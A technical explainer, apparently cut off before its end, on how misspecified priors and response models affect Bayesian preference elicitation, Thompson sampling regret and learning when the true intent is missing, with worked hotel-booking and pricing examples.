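# Misspecified priors in interactive learning: how wrong assumptions about what a user wants affect inference and recovery

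## How a learner asks questions and infers what a user wants

An interactive learner is a computer system that works out what a user wants from the user's answers to questions or from the choices the user makes. Household robots, recommendation services and travel-booking chatbots can all work this way. The system starts with assumptions about which wishes are possible, how common each is, and how a person with a given wish tends to answer. Its prior is the set of initial probabilities it gives to the possible wishes. A prior is misspecified when it gives the user's actual wish far too little probability, or none.

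Statisticians, economists and roboticists often use different words for the same things, so this section defines its terms. The *intent* is what the user wants from the task. It may be one item on a list ("lowest price") or, more often in robotics, a set of weights for how much the user cares about each feature. The *hypothesis space* is the set of intents to which the learner gives nonzero probability. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities the learner gives those intents after taking an answer into account. "Belief" here means only these probabilities.

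### The loop

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, built the cycle for a robot that shows a person two movements and asks which is better. The steps are much the same elsewhere:

1. Start with a prior over the possible intents.
2. Score the available questions and pick the one that should reduce uncertainty most.
3. Put it to the user and record the answer.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the prior and the answer into a posterior.
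5. Treat that posterior as the prior for the next question and go back to step 2.
6. When the questions run out, or stop being worth the user's time, act on the latest posterior.

Bıyık and colleagues pick questions one at a time because finding the best whole sequence in advance is, in general, computationally intractable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use a tree search to look further ahead, since a question that reveals only a little can lead to a more informative one. To decide when to stop, Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer. They prove that the robot should stop exactly when every remaining question's penalty exceeds the information it is expected to provide.

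Inferring what a user wants is a separate step from choosing what to recommend. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, distinguish the belief about the user's preferences, the policy that turns this belief into a probability for each available option, and the option that the system finally recommends. The standard way to choose an option is to maximize expected utility, which means averaging each option's value over the user's possible intents, weighted by their probabilities, and taking the option with the highest average. Quite different beliefs can lead to the same option, so one good recommendation is weak evidence that the belief behind it is right.

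### One update by hand

Suppose a hotel-booking assistant assigns probability 0.90 to the user wanting the lowest price, 0.09 to the best location and 0.01 to a quiet room, but the user wants a quiet room. The assistant can ask "Does price matter most?" or "Does quiet matter most?", and answers match the user's true intent 80% of the time.

The numbers are invented, but the lean towards price is plausible. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that language models without specific training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

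Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of an intent θ after question q and answer a:

P(θ | q, a) = P(a | q, θ) × P(θ) ÷ P(a | q)

P(θ) is the prior. P(a | q, θ) is the *response model*, the probability that a user with intent θ would give this answer. P(a | q) is the overall probability of the answer, averaged over all intents and weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

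Suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants quiet, and the user truthfully says yes. A user who wants quiet says yes with probability 0.8, while a user who wants a low price or a good location says yes by mistake with probability 0.2.

| Intent | Prior | Probability of "yes" | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.874 |
| Best location | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.087 |
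| Quiet room | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.206 | 1.000 |

The answer quadruples the odds that the user wants quiet, from 1:99 to 4:99, but the probability is still below 4%. An assistant that books for the most probable intent would therefore book the cheapest room, which is wrong even though the user answered truthfully and the assistant updated correctly. If the user had mistakenly said no, the probability of quiet would have dropped to about 0.25%.

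### How a user with a given intent answers

A flat 80% is about the simplest response model there is. Most systems use one in which mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options widens. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. Each option has a reward, a number for how good it is under a given intent, and the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. For a choice between A and B:

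P(user picks A | θ) = exp(β·R(A)) ÷ [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards under intent θ, and β is the *rationality parameter*. Researchers call the general form Boltzmann-rational choice. The two-option case is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

The probability that a user picks A over B depends only on β and the difference between their rewards. If A's reward is one unit higher, a user with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and a user with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. At β = 0, the user picks each option half the time. In the hotel example, a probability of 80% means that β times the reward difference is about 1.39.

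The same formula covers feedback that does not look like a choice. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice of one movement from all those the person could have shown, and switching a robot off as a choice of "off" over letting it continue. The learner then has to guess what the alternatives were, and a wrong guess is another source of error in the response model.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a user's answers alone cannot identify β, and estimating it takes a calibration task with known rewards. Under the formula, a careful user with mild preferences can produce the same pattern of answers as a careless user with strong ones. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on β as well as on the rewards, and estimate both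 together from a person's observed behaviour.

As β grows without limit, the learner treats every answer as infallible. Each answer becomes a hard constraint, and any intent that disagrees with it drops to probability zero and stays there. Where the intent is a set of weights, each comparison splits the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. Wang and colleagues object to this because people give confused answers, and a single one can then exclude the true preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such an answer lowers the probability of the true preference but cannot reduce it to zero.

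### Choosing the next question

To choose well, the learner needs a score for questions that it has not asked yet. The usual score is *expected information gain*, which *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits to work by Lindley in 1956. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: add up −p·log₂(p) over all the intents, where p is each intent's probability. Entropy is zero for a learner that is certain. Three equally probable intents have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the hotel assistant's prior has only 0.52, so the assistant is fairly sure of itself before the conversation begins. The expected information gain of a question q is

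EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σₐ P(a | q) · H(θ | q, a)

where H(θ) is the entropy now and H(θ | q, a) is the entropy after answer a. In words, it is the learner's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards, averaged over the possible answers. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give some equivalent readings. The same quantity is the mutual information between the answer and the intent. It is also the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, where KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another.

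This is an average, and a single answer can leave the learner less certain. The truthful "yes" in the table raises the hotel assistant's entropy from 0.52 to 0.66 bits, because it is evidence against the intent the assistant had rated most probable.

Bıyık and colleagues use another form of expected information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's own uncertainty when answering. A good question is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the user can give with confidence. An older method, volume removal, scores questions by how much of the hypothesis space an answer is expected to eliminate, regardless of whether anyone could answer them. A robot using this method that knows only that the preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would split the range in half, but hardly anyone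 could tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, from which the robot learns nothing.

Every probability in the formula comes from the learner's own prior and response model. The hotel assistant predicts a "yes" to the quiet question with probability 0.206, the total in the table, but this user will say yes with probability 0.8. This error carries over into its scores, and with this prior the price question scores higher than the quiet one. Rainforth and colleagues accept that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that produces the data. They call this dependence arguably unavoidable, since the learner is reasoning about answers it does not have yet, and they add that cruder heuristics can work better where nobody can build an accurate model.

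### Robots and chatbots that run the loop

Researchers have tested such loops on real users, mostly in small studies. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 for a task with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order. Users found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They compared the resulting behaviour only in the two simulated tasks, and in both they preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. The advantage over questions picked at random is less settled. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) fitted a model to the ratings from its user study and estimated that a better rating was 1.95 times as likely with information-gain questions as with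 random ones, but the result was right at the usual threshold of significance (p ≈ 0.05).

A robot's prior may mistake a user's inattention for a preference. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a user teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by demonstrating the movement, but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot computes its prior from these demonstrations. It then asks pairwise questions, but uses the early ones to correct the prior instead of learning anything new.

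The researchers compared this with a prior that keeps what the demonstrations reliably revealed, assumes nothing about the neglected features, and sets the weights of irrelevant objects near zero. In simulation, the corrected prior did 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Correcting only the weights of irrelevant objects produced just part of this improvement, so much of it seems to come from discarding the misleading preferences. A study with 12 people also found a large benefit, but the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which a deployed robot would have to infer.

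Participants in these studies answer few questions. Those in the user study of *CRED* (2026), a method for generating robot preference questions, answered six per task, and those in the coffee study answered ten. A prior that would have little effect after fifty answers can still determine what the robot does after six.

Language models can run a similar loop in ordinary conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) introduced Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE). A language model interviews the user, and a model then predicts the user's judgements from the transcript. In the main experiments, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and made the predictions. Depending on the condition, it made up examples for the user to label, asked yes-or-no questions about general tastes, or asked open-ended questions.

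Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a well-formed email address. The model interviewed some of them, while others wrote a prompt describing their preferences or, for the news articles, labelled existing examples. The participants and the model then judged the same new cases. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each person's answers, and how quickly that probability rose over the five minutes. Open-ended questions did better than the alternatives for news articles and email addresses, and about as well as written prompts for the moral cases. Users generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt. Each method was tested on only 20 to 30 people per subject, too few to settle smaller differences.

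GATE's starting assumptions about a user are implicit in the trained model rather than written as an explicit prior. The system prompts GPT-4 to ask informative questions, without calculating information gain or applying Bayes' rule. The model can guess a user's answers before any interview, and Li and colleagues used that guess as the baseline for measuring improvement.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task in which every quantity is explicit. A simulated user has preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a five-point scale from strongly wanting low values to strongly wanting high ones. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which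 one the user chose. The assistant does not select its own questions, but the task otherwise follows the interactive learning loop.

Their Bayesian assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users, rules out those who would have chosen differently, and recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the remaining preferences. On new sets of flights, it picks the right one 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Human volunteers in the same role, tested with 48 of the users, reached 47% after five rounds. The Bayesian assistant's assumptions are all true by construction: the real user is on the list, no other user starts with a higher probability, and simulated users always choose their best flight. So 81% is roughly the accuracy achievable from five answers in this task when nothing is misspecified.

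### Three wrong assumptions

Outside a simulation those conditions can fail separately, and the consequences differ.

The hotel assistant, as described, gives the true intent too little probability. Informative answers multiply the odds that the user wants quiet, so enough of them can make it the most probable intent. Until then, the assistant may make bookings the user doesn't want. Wang and colleagues describe this general pattern, in which the posterior stays close to the prior when there are few comparisons, but the answers outweigh the prior as comparisons accumulate.

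Suppose instead that the designers left quiet off the list. Its prior probability is then zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, no number of answers can raise it.

The response model can be wrong even when the prior is good. An assistant that treats answers as 99% reliable when they are actually 80% reliable gives each one too much weight, so further questions can make it more confident without making it more accurate. Overestimating reliability seems to be the more serious error, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

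A prior is misspecified only when it gets an intent's probability wrong, but a faulty response model can cause that error. The coffee-carrying robot's software, for example, interpreted the demonstrations as if the user had attended equally to every feature. That was a mistake about how people behave, and the software then used the resulting belief as the prior for its questions.

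## When the true intent starts with too little probability

The hotel assistant assigns a probability of 1% to what its user really wants, a quiet room. Truthful answers will eventually correct this, and simple arithmetic gives the number of answers needed.

### Counting the answers

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an intent by how much better that intent predicts the answer than its rivals do. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

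log-odds after the answer = log-odds before + log [P(a | true intent) ÷ P(a | rivals)]

The last term is the evidence in the answer. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. When the assistant asks whether quiet matters most, a user who wants quiet says yes with probability 0.8. Users who want a low price and users who want a good location each say yes with probability 0.2, so these two intents can count as a single rival. A yes adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 nats in favour of quiet, and a no subtracts the same amount. If the user wants quiet, the average gain is 0.83 nats per answer, which is the KL divergence between the answers such a user gives and the answers expected under the rival intents.

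Odds of 1:99 put the assistant 4.60 nats short of even. Dividing by 0.83 gives about 5.5 questions. From a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 it takes about 11, so a prior that is a hundred times worse only doubles the work. The same division for other cases gives:

| Starting probability of the true intent | Answers 60% reliable | Answers 80% reliable | Answers 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 57 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
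| 1 in 10,000 | 114 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 170 | 17 | 5.2 |

Careless answers slow recovery far more than a low starting probability does. Reducing the reliability of the user's answers from 80% to 60% multiplies the number of questions needed by ten, while reducing the true intent's starting probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only triples it.

These figures are averages, but each actual answer is either yes or no. Three more yeses than noes bring the odds of quiet to 64:99, so price is still more likely. The assistant needs four more yeses than noes for quiet to become the favourite. It has that lead about 66% of the time after six questions and about 88% of the time after ten. If it had started with equal probabilities for the three intents, quiet would be the favourite after six questions 90% of the time.

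Mistaken answers early on can greatly lower the true intent's probability. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove that the reciprocal of this probability stays the same on average from one update to the next. In the hotel example, the reciprocal starts at 100. A yes lowers it to about 26 and a mistaken no raises it to 397, and the average weighted by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, is again 100. So most users see steady progress, while a few see the assistant become much more wrong. The same property implies that, if the response model is right, the true intent's probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

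All of this assumes that the assistant keeps asking about quiet. Asking about price instead makes quiet more probable relative to price, but not relative to location, because users who want quiet and users who want location answer no equally often. Location started out nine times as probable as quiet, and it stays that way however often the assistant asks about price.

### Probability zero

An intent left off the list starts with log-odds of minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can raise. Cromwell's rule is therefore to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who named the rule, would have left about one chance in a million even for the moon being made of green cheese. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland's assembly to consider that it might be mistaken.

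If the true intent starts with a probability of one in a million, it needs 17 answers to recover when answers are 80% reliable. That is more than most users will give, but an intent that starts at zero can never recover. A prior that puts probability 1 on a single intent also breaks the rule against zero probabilities, because every other intent then gets zero. Mixing the designer's prior with a flat one gives every listed intent some probability. This doesn't help if the true intent is unlisted, because the posterior can then only move among wrong intents.

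### A question plan built for the wrong users

A wrong prior also wastes questions even when every answer is correct, because the learner uses the prior to decide what to ask first. Suppose a booking service's users have four possible intents, A, B, C and D, and the service plans its yes-or-no questions in advance. Its prior gives A the highest probability, so it asks about A first, then B, then whether the intent is C or D.

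| Intent | True frequency | Assumed frequency | Questions under the service's plan | Questions under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3 | 1 |

Under the true frequencies, the best plan takes 1.75 questions on average and the service's plan takes 2.625. The 1.75 is the entropy of the true frequencies in bits, and by a standard result of information theory, the extra 0.875 is the KL divergence of the true frequencies from the assumed ones. Their sum is called the cross-entropy. The service's average equals the cross-entropy exactly because every assumed frequency is a power of one half. For other priors, a plan that allots each intent log₂(1/assumed frequency) questions, rounded up, averages less than one question above the cross-entropy.

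Without a prior, the service could split the four intents into pairs and finish in two questions every time, so this prior is worse than none. The service would not detect this from its own calculations, because its plan should also take 1.75 questions on average under the assumed frequencies.

The waste can grow much larger when there are more intents. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2024) studies targets that lie on an ordered scale, such as the most a user will pay for a room. Each question compares the target with one value on the scale. The natural strategy is to ask about the median of the prior, then repeat on the side that remains. On average, this takes at most one comparison more than the entropy if the prior is right, but the number can be proportional to the length of the scale if the prior is wrong. Suppose a prior over 1,000 prices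 puts 60% of its probability on the lowest, 60% of the remainder on the next, and so on. The strategy then checks the prices one at a time, so finding the limit of a user at the top of the scale takes nearly 1,000 comparisons, compared with about 10 if each question halved the range.

Dinitz and colleagues argue that KL divergence is a poor measure of error on such a scale. It doesn't account for distance, so a prior that is off by one place can score as badly as one that is off by hundreds, and it becomes infinite if the prior gives zero probability to a value that occurs. They use the earth mover's distance instead, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Their algorithm alternates between median questions and ordinary searches at the two ends of the remaining range, with each round longer than the last.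 The expected number of comparisons grows with the entropy plus the logarithm of the earth mover's distance. However, the constants in the proof are large. For an entropy of 3 bits and an earth mover's distance of 16 places, the proof guarantees only that the expected number is at most 68, which is too high a limit to be useful on a scale of 1,000.

Dinitz and Dong (2026), in *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions*, extend the result to trees, such as a catalogue with nested categories, where each question reveals which branch the target is on. The number of extra questions caused by the prediction error now also grows with a measure of how intricately the tree branches. Dinitz and Dong prove that, in general, neither the questions due to entropy nor those due to prediction error can be avoided. The entropy term remains even with a perfect prior, and on some trees a wrong prior adds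 the full error term even when the target is always the same.

### Why "some probability" says little about a short conversation

Giving the true intent some probability does not guarantee that a learner will find it in a short interaction. Imperfect priors are often defended on the grounds that they contain this "grain of truth", and Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, accept that Bayesian methods should then converge on the best choice over very long interactions. Their counterexample is a news site with a new visitor, who may leave after only a handful of recommended articles, too few for the argument to apply.

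Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million are both grains of truth, but the table of answers shows that when answers are 80% reliable, the learner needs about six to overcome the first and 17 to overcome the second. If the user stops after eight answers, the learner has probably recovered from the first error but not the second.

To measure how much the delay harms performance, we need a learner that acts as it learns. Simchowitz and colleagues mainly analyse *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson introduced in 1933 for clinical trials. At each step, the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it currently gives to that action being best. If the hotel assistant used Thompson sampling, it would begin by offering the cheapest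 room 90% of the time, a central one 9% of the time and a quiet one 1% of the time. It would ask no separate questions and learn only from how its offers turn out.

Researchers score such methods by *regret*, the reward lost compared with taking the best action at every step. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, show that with any correct prior, Thompson sampling's average regret over n steps with K actions is at most 14√(nK), for rewards between 0 and 1. No method can improve on this bound for every prior by more than a constant factor.

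A correct prior can also be very vague without doing much lasting harm. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies rewards that depend linearly on unknown weights, with a bell-curve prior over the weights. A wider prior raises the bound on regret by a one-time amount for initial exploration, but the rate at which regret builds up afterwards doesn't depend on the width. Both results average over users who are distributed as the prior assumes, so neither covers a prior that is confident and wrong.

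### How much reward a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz and colleagues compare two copies of Thompson sampling serving the same population of users, one with the correct prior and one with a wrong prior. The difference in their expected total reward is at most

2 × H² × B × TV

H is the number of steps. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. TV is the *total variation distance* between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If 11% of hotel users want quiet and 80% want the lowest price, while the assistant assumes 1% and 90%, the distance is 0.10.

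One factor of H arises because the two copies can diverge at any of the H steps. At each step, their posteriors differ by at most 2 × TV on average, and so do their probabilities of choosing each action. The gap between the posteriors is much larger after some histories, but these are rare enough for the average to hold. The chance that the copies diverge at some point in the H steps is therefore at most 2 × H × TV. The second factor of H arises because a copy that has gone wrong may lose up to B on every step.

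The bound is weak for most conversations. Total loss can never exceed H × B, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). For six steps, that threshold is about 0.083, and the hotel assistant's distance of 0.10 is above it. At a distance of 0.01, the bound limits the loss to 0.72 out of 6 over six steps and 8 out of 20 over twenty. From fifty steps onward, it no longer rules out the learner losing everything.

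The proof also requires the assistant's behaviour to change gradually with its beliefs. Thompson sampling meets this condition, but an assistant that always books for the most probable intent does not, because a very small change in the prior can change its choice when two intents are almost equally probable.

A matching lower bound shows that the loss from a wrong prior can grow as H². Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case with many ordinary actions, one of which pays well, and a special action that has a small probability ε of being the best of all. When the special action is not the best, its low payoff reveals which ordinary action pays well. With the correct prior, Thompson sampling tries the special action with probability about ε at each step, and once it has done so, it earns nearly the maximum. The wrong prior gives the special action no chance of being best, so Thompson sampling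 with that prior never tries it and keeps guessing among the ordinary actions. The difference in total reward is about εH²/2, a quarter of the upper bound. Simchowitz and colleagues call the construction "rather contrived", and it needs far more actions than steps, so the loss with real priors may well be smaller.

Their simulations include a less extreme case, with 20 actions, ten steps and 16 possible tasks, four of which have 90% of the probability. With the correct prior, Thompson sampling typically began with the best action for one of those four. With a flat prior, it spread its first attempts over the best actions for all 16. Four other actions could quickly identify the task, but neither version ever took them because they never give a high reward. A method that looks one step ahead did take them, and with the correct prior it beat every version of Thompson sampling. So part of Thompson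 sampling's loss in this simulation came from how it chose actions, and correcting the prior would not have removed it.

### One user with one fixed intent

The bound from Simchowitz and colleagues applies to an average over a population. For a single user who wants quiet, the correct prior would put all its probability on quiet. The hotel assistant's distance from that prior is 0.99, so the bound is useless.

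Liu and Li study the case where one hypothesis is true throughout. In their simplest example there are two actions and two hypotheses, and the true hypothesis starts with probability p. Over T steps, the regret of Thompson sampling grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by about seven. They also construct cases where the regret grows at these rates. However, the constant in the poor-prior case is only about 0.004, so the theorem is much more informative about how the loss scales than about its size after twenty steps.

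In the construction for a poor prior, the first action gives an average reward slightly above one half under the true hypothesis and slightly below one half under the false one. The second action gives one half under both, so its results can't help tell the hypotheses apart. Thompson sampling takes the first action with probability p, and its belief cannot change until it does. At p = 0.01, there is a 94% chance that it goes six steps without trying the better action, and a 37% chance that it goes a hundred.

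This is much slower than the recovery in the table of answers, where the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/p because the assistant asks about quiet whatever it believes. In Liu and Li's case, the wait for the first piece of evidence grows with 1/p itself, because the learner gathers evidence only by acting on a hypothesis it considers unlikely. A hotel assistant that learned only from its bookings would be in this position if a user's reaction to a cheap room gave it no information about noise. One direct question would provide that information. Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

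### Whether the loss fades with time

More recent work gives a sharper account of what happens over long interactions. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, bound the average regret per step of Thompson sampling with a wrong prior. For K actions, T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

√(K · ln K ÷ 2T) + √(K/2 · KL)

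KL is the divergence of the true prior from the assumed one, for each action. The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, which shrinks as T grows. The second is the penalty for the wrong prior, which does not depend on T. The total loss from the wrong prior therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues grows with the square of that number.

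The two results are compatible because they cover different errors. Cai and colleagues assume that the payoff of one action reveals nothing about another, which rules out the special action in the contrived case. The wrong prior in that case also gives zero probability to something that can happen, so the KL divergence is infinite and the newer bound sets no limit on the loss. The bound is also of little use for short conversations, because with ten actions and ten steps its first term alone is above 1, the largest possible loss per step.

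Cai and colleagues attribute the lasting penalty to the way Thompson sampling gathers data, which can prevent the usual outcome of data eventually overwhelming the prior. If the model is correct, an action whose prior probability of being best is below 1/T gets less than one try in T steps on average. With an accurate prior, the learner therefore wastes little time on hopeless options, but if the prior is wrong about such an action, the learner collects no data that could correct it. Cai and colleagues also construct an example in which the loss per step stays constant, so the penalty is not just a weakness of the proof.

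Older guarantees that regret per step falls to zero are still correct. They apply to one fixed problem, with a prior that excludes nothing, as the number of steps grows. In the worst-case results, the problem can get harder as the interaction gets longer, with less and less prior probability on the truth. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations consistent with the older guarantees: regret kept growing at the same long-run rate when the mean, variance and correlations of a bell-curve prior were changed. Such a prior gives every value some probability, and the errors tested were moderate, so the result is reassuring for long runs with mildly wrong priors but is little evidence about the first ten steps with a badly wrong one.

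*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that use each user's features and whose prior is implicit in a trained prediction model. The penalty per step is at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is how much worse the model predicts outcomes than the best possible predictor. This penalty also does not fade with time. In the paper's experiments, including a simulated news recommender with ten articles and 500 steps, models with lower prediction loss also had lower regret. Developers can compare candidate priors before deployment by measuring each model's prediction loss on past users. The size of the penalty is harder to establish, because nobody knows the loss of the best possible predictor.

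## When the true intent is not among the possibilities considered

If the hotel assistant's list of possible goals leaves out quiet, the user's answers can only shift probability between lowest price and best location, and the user wants neither. The assistant can still apply Bayes' rule, and the calculation gives no sign that the user's real goal is missing.

### Where belief goes

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where belief ends up when the truth is not among the hypotheses considered. His theorem covers data that the learner doesn't choose, such as a long series of independent answers to the same question. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) states the theorem for a finite list of hypotheses. As data accumulate, probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data.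 A true hypothesis has a divergence of zero, so belief goes to the truth if it is on the list. Otherwise belief goes to the listed hypothesis that predicts the data best.

The counting of evidence from the hotel example explains why. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short derivation for two hypotheses, A and B. After t answers,

log-odds of A over B ≈ prior log-odds + t × (KL of B − KL of A)

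where each KL divergence runs from the true distribution of answers to the one that the hypothesis predicts. If A is even slightly closer to the truth than B, the last term grows without limit, and the probability of A approaches one. The formula contains only the difference between the two divergences, so it makes no difference to the final belief whether A fits well or badly.

Suppose the assistant repeatedly offers a choice between a cheap room outside the centre and a more expensive one in the centre. It expects someone who wants the lowest price to pick the cheap room 80% of the time, and someone who wants the best location to pick it 20% of the time. The actual user cares about noise. Rooms outside the centre are often quieter, but cheap ones can have thin walls, so this user picks the cheap room 60% of the time.

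| Intent on the list | Predicted share of cheap choices | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 80% | 0.105 nats |
| Best location | 20% | 0.382 nats |

Each answer favors price over location by an average of 0.277 nats. If the user picks the cheap room 30 times out of 50, and the two intents started with equal odds, the odds of price over location are more than a million to one. The assistant becomes practically certain of the wrong intent because, although price predicts this user's choices badly, location predicts them even worse. A small KL divergence also does not mean that an intent leads to good bookings, because the divergence measures only how well the intent predicts answers to the questions asked.

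Asking a different question can make the assistant equally certain of a different intent. Users who want quiet give the same answer to the question about price as users who want a good location. If the assistant asks only that question, the answers perfectly fit a user who wants a good location, and the assistant comes to believe that this is what the user wants.

The theorem assumes that every hypothesis on the list gives each possible answer a nonzero probability. The Bayesian flight-booking assistant, which treats every choice as infallible, breaks this assumption. A real user who matches none of its 624 profiles could leave it with no hypotheses.

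Bervoets and colleagues study a learner that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior, and a smaller part each time. They prove that its predictions approach those of the best *mixture* of its hypotheses. In the hotel example, that mixture is two thirds price and one third location, which predicts the cheap room exactly 60% of the time. The learner would then forecast this user's choices correctly and stay unsure about the intent, but it would not have learned anything about noise. Underreacting alone does not produce this result, because a learner that gives every answer the same reduced weight inside Bayes' rule reaches the same beliefs as an ordinary Bayesian learner, only later.

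### A seller whose prices determine her data

So far the questions have been fixed, but in many applications the learner's actions determine what it sees. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) was the first paper to analyse deliberate experimentation by a Bayesian learner whose prior excludes the truth. Its main example is a seller who doesn't know how strongly demand responds to price.

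The example builds on one by the economist Yaw Nyarko from 1991. The seller believes that customers are equally sensitive to price at every price level, but they are actually insensitive at low prices and very sensitive at high ones. When she charges a low price, she sees little sensitivity, assumes the same is true at every price, and raises the price. At the high price she sees great sensitivity and lowers it again. Nyarko's seller has only these two prices and alternates between them forever.

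Fudenberg and his co-authors add a middle price. They label the prices −1, 0 and 1 and scale profits to keep the algebra simple. The seller considers two profit functions possible, −a(a − 2) and −a(a + 2), where a is the price. The true function is −a² − 0.3.

| Price | Profit if the high price is best | Profit if the low price is best | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−1) | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
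| Middle (0) | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High (1) | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

She observes profit continuously, with random noise of standard deviation σ. With this kind of noise, the KL divergence of a hypothesis is the squared gap between predicted and true profit, divided by 2σ².

Suppose she is nearly sure that the high price is best, and charges it. She expects a profit of 1 and gets −1.3 on average, a gap of 2.3. The other hypothesis predicts −3, a gap of only 1.7, so the results favour it and her confidence falls. Her confidence also falls if she is nearly sure that the low price is best. Her belief therefore drifts towards the middle from both ends, at a rate of 1.2/σ² nats per unit of time.

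The outcome in the middle depends on her patience. Let p be her probability that the high price is best. She then expects a profit of 4p − 3 from the high price, 1 − 4p from the low price and 0 from the middle one. A seller who cares only about current profit charges the high price when p is above 3/4, the low price when p is below 1/4, and the middle price in between. If she starts at p = 0.9, her belief drifts down to 3/4 and she switches to the middle price. Both hypotheses predict the same profit there, so nothing she observes can change her belief, and she stays at that price for good.

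A patient seller reasons that a period of experimenting could pay off. At even odds, the high and low prices each have an expected profit of −1, so experimenting seems to cost her 1 per unit of time compared with the middle price. In return, she expects to discover which price is best and to earn 1 per unit of time from then on. Her discount rate r measures impatience, since profit at time t counts for e^(−rt) as much as profit now. Solving her optimization problem gives the value she expects from experimenting, starting at even odds:

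2 ÷ √(1 + rσ²/2) − 1

The middle price is worth 0, so she experiments if the value of experimenting is positive, which is true when r is below 6/σ². The middle price compares best with experimenting at even odds, so if she rejects it there, she never charges it.

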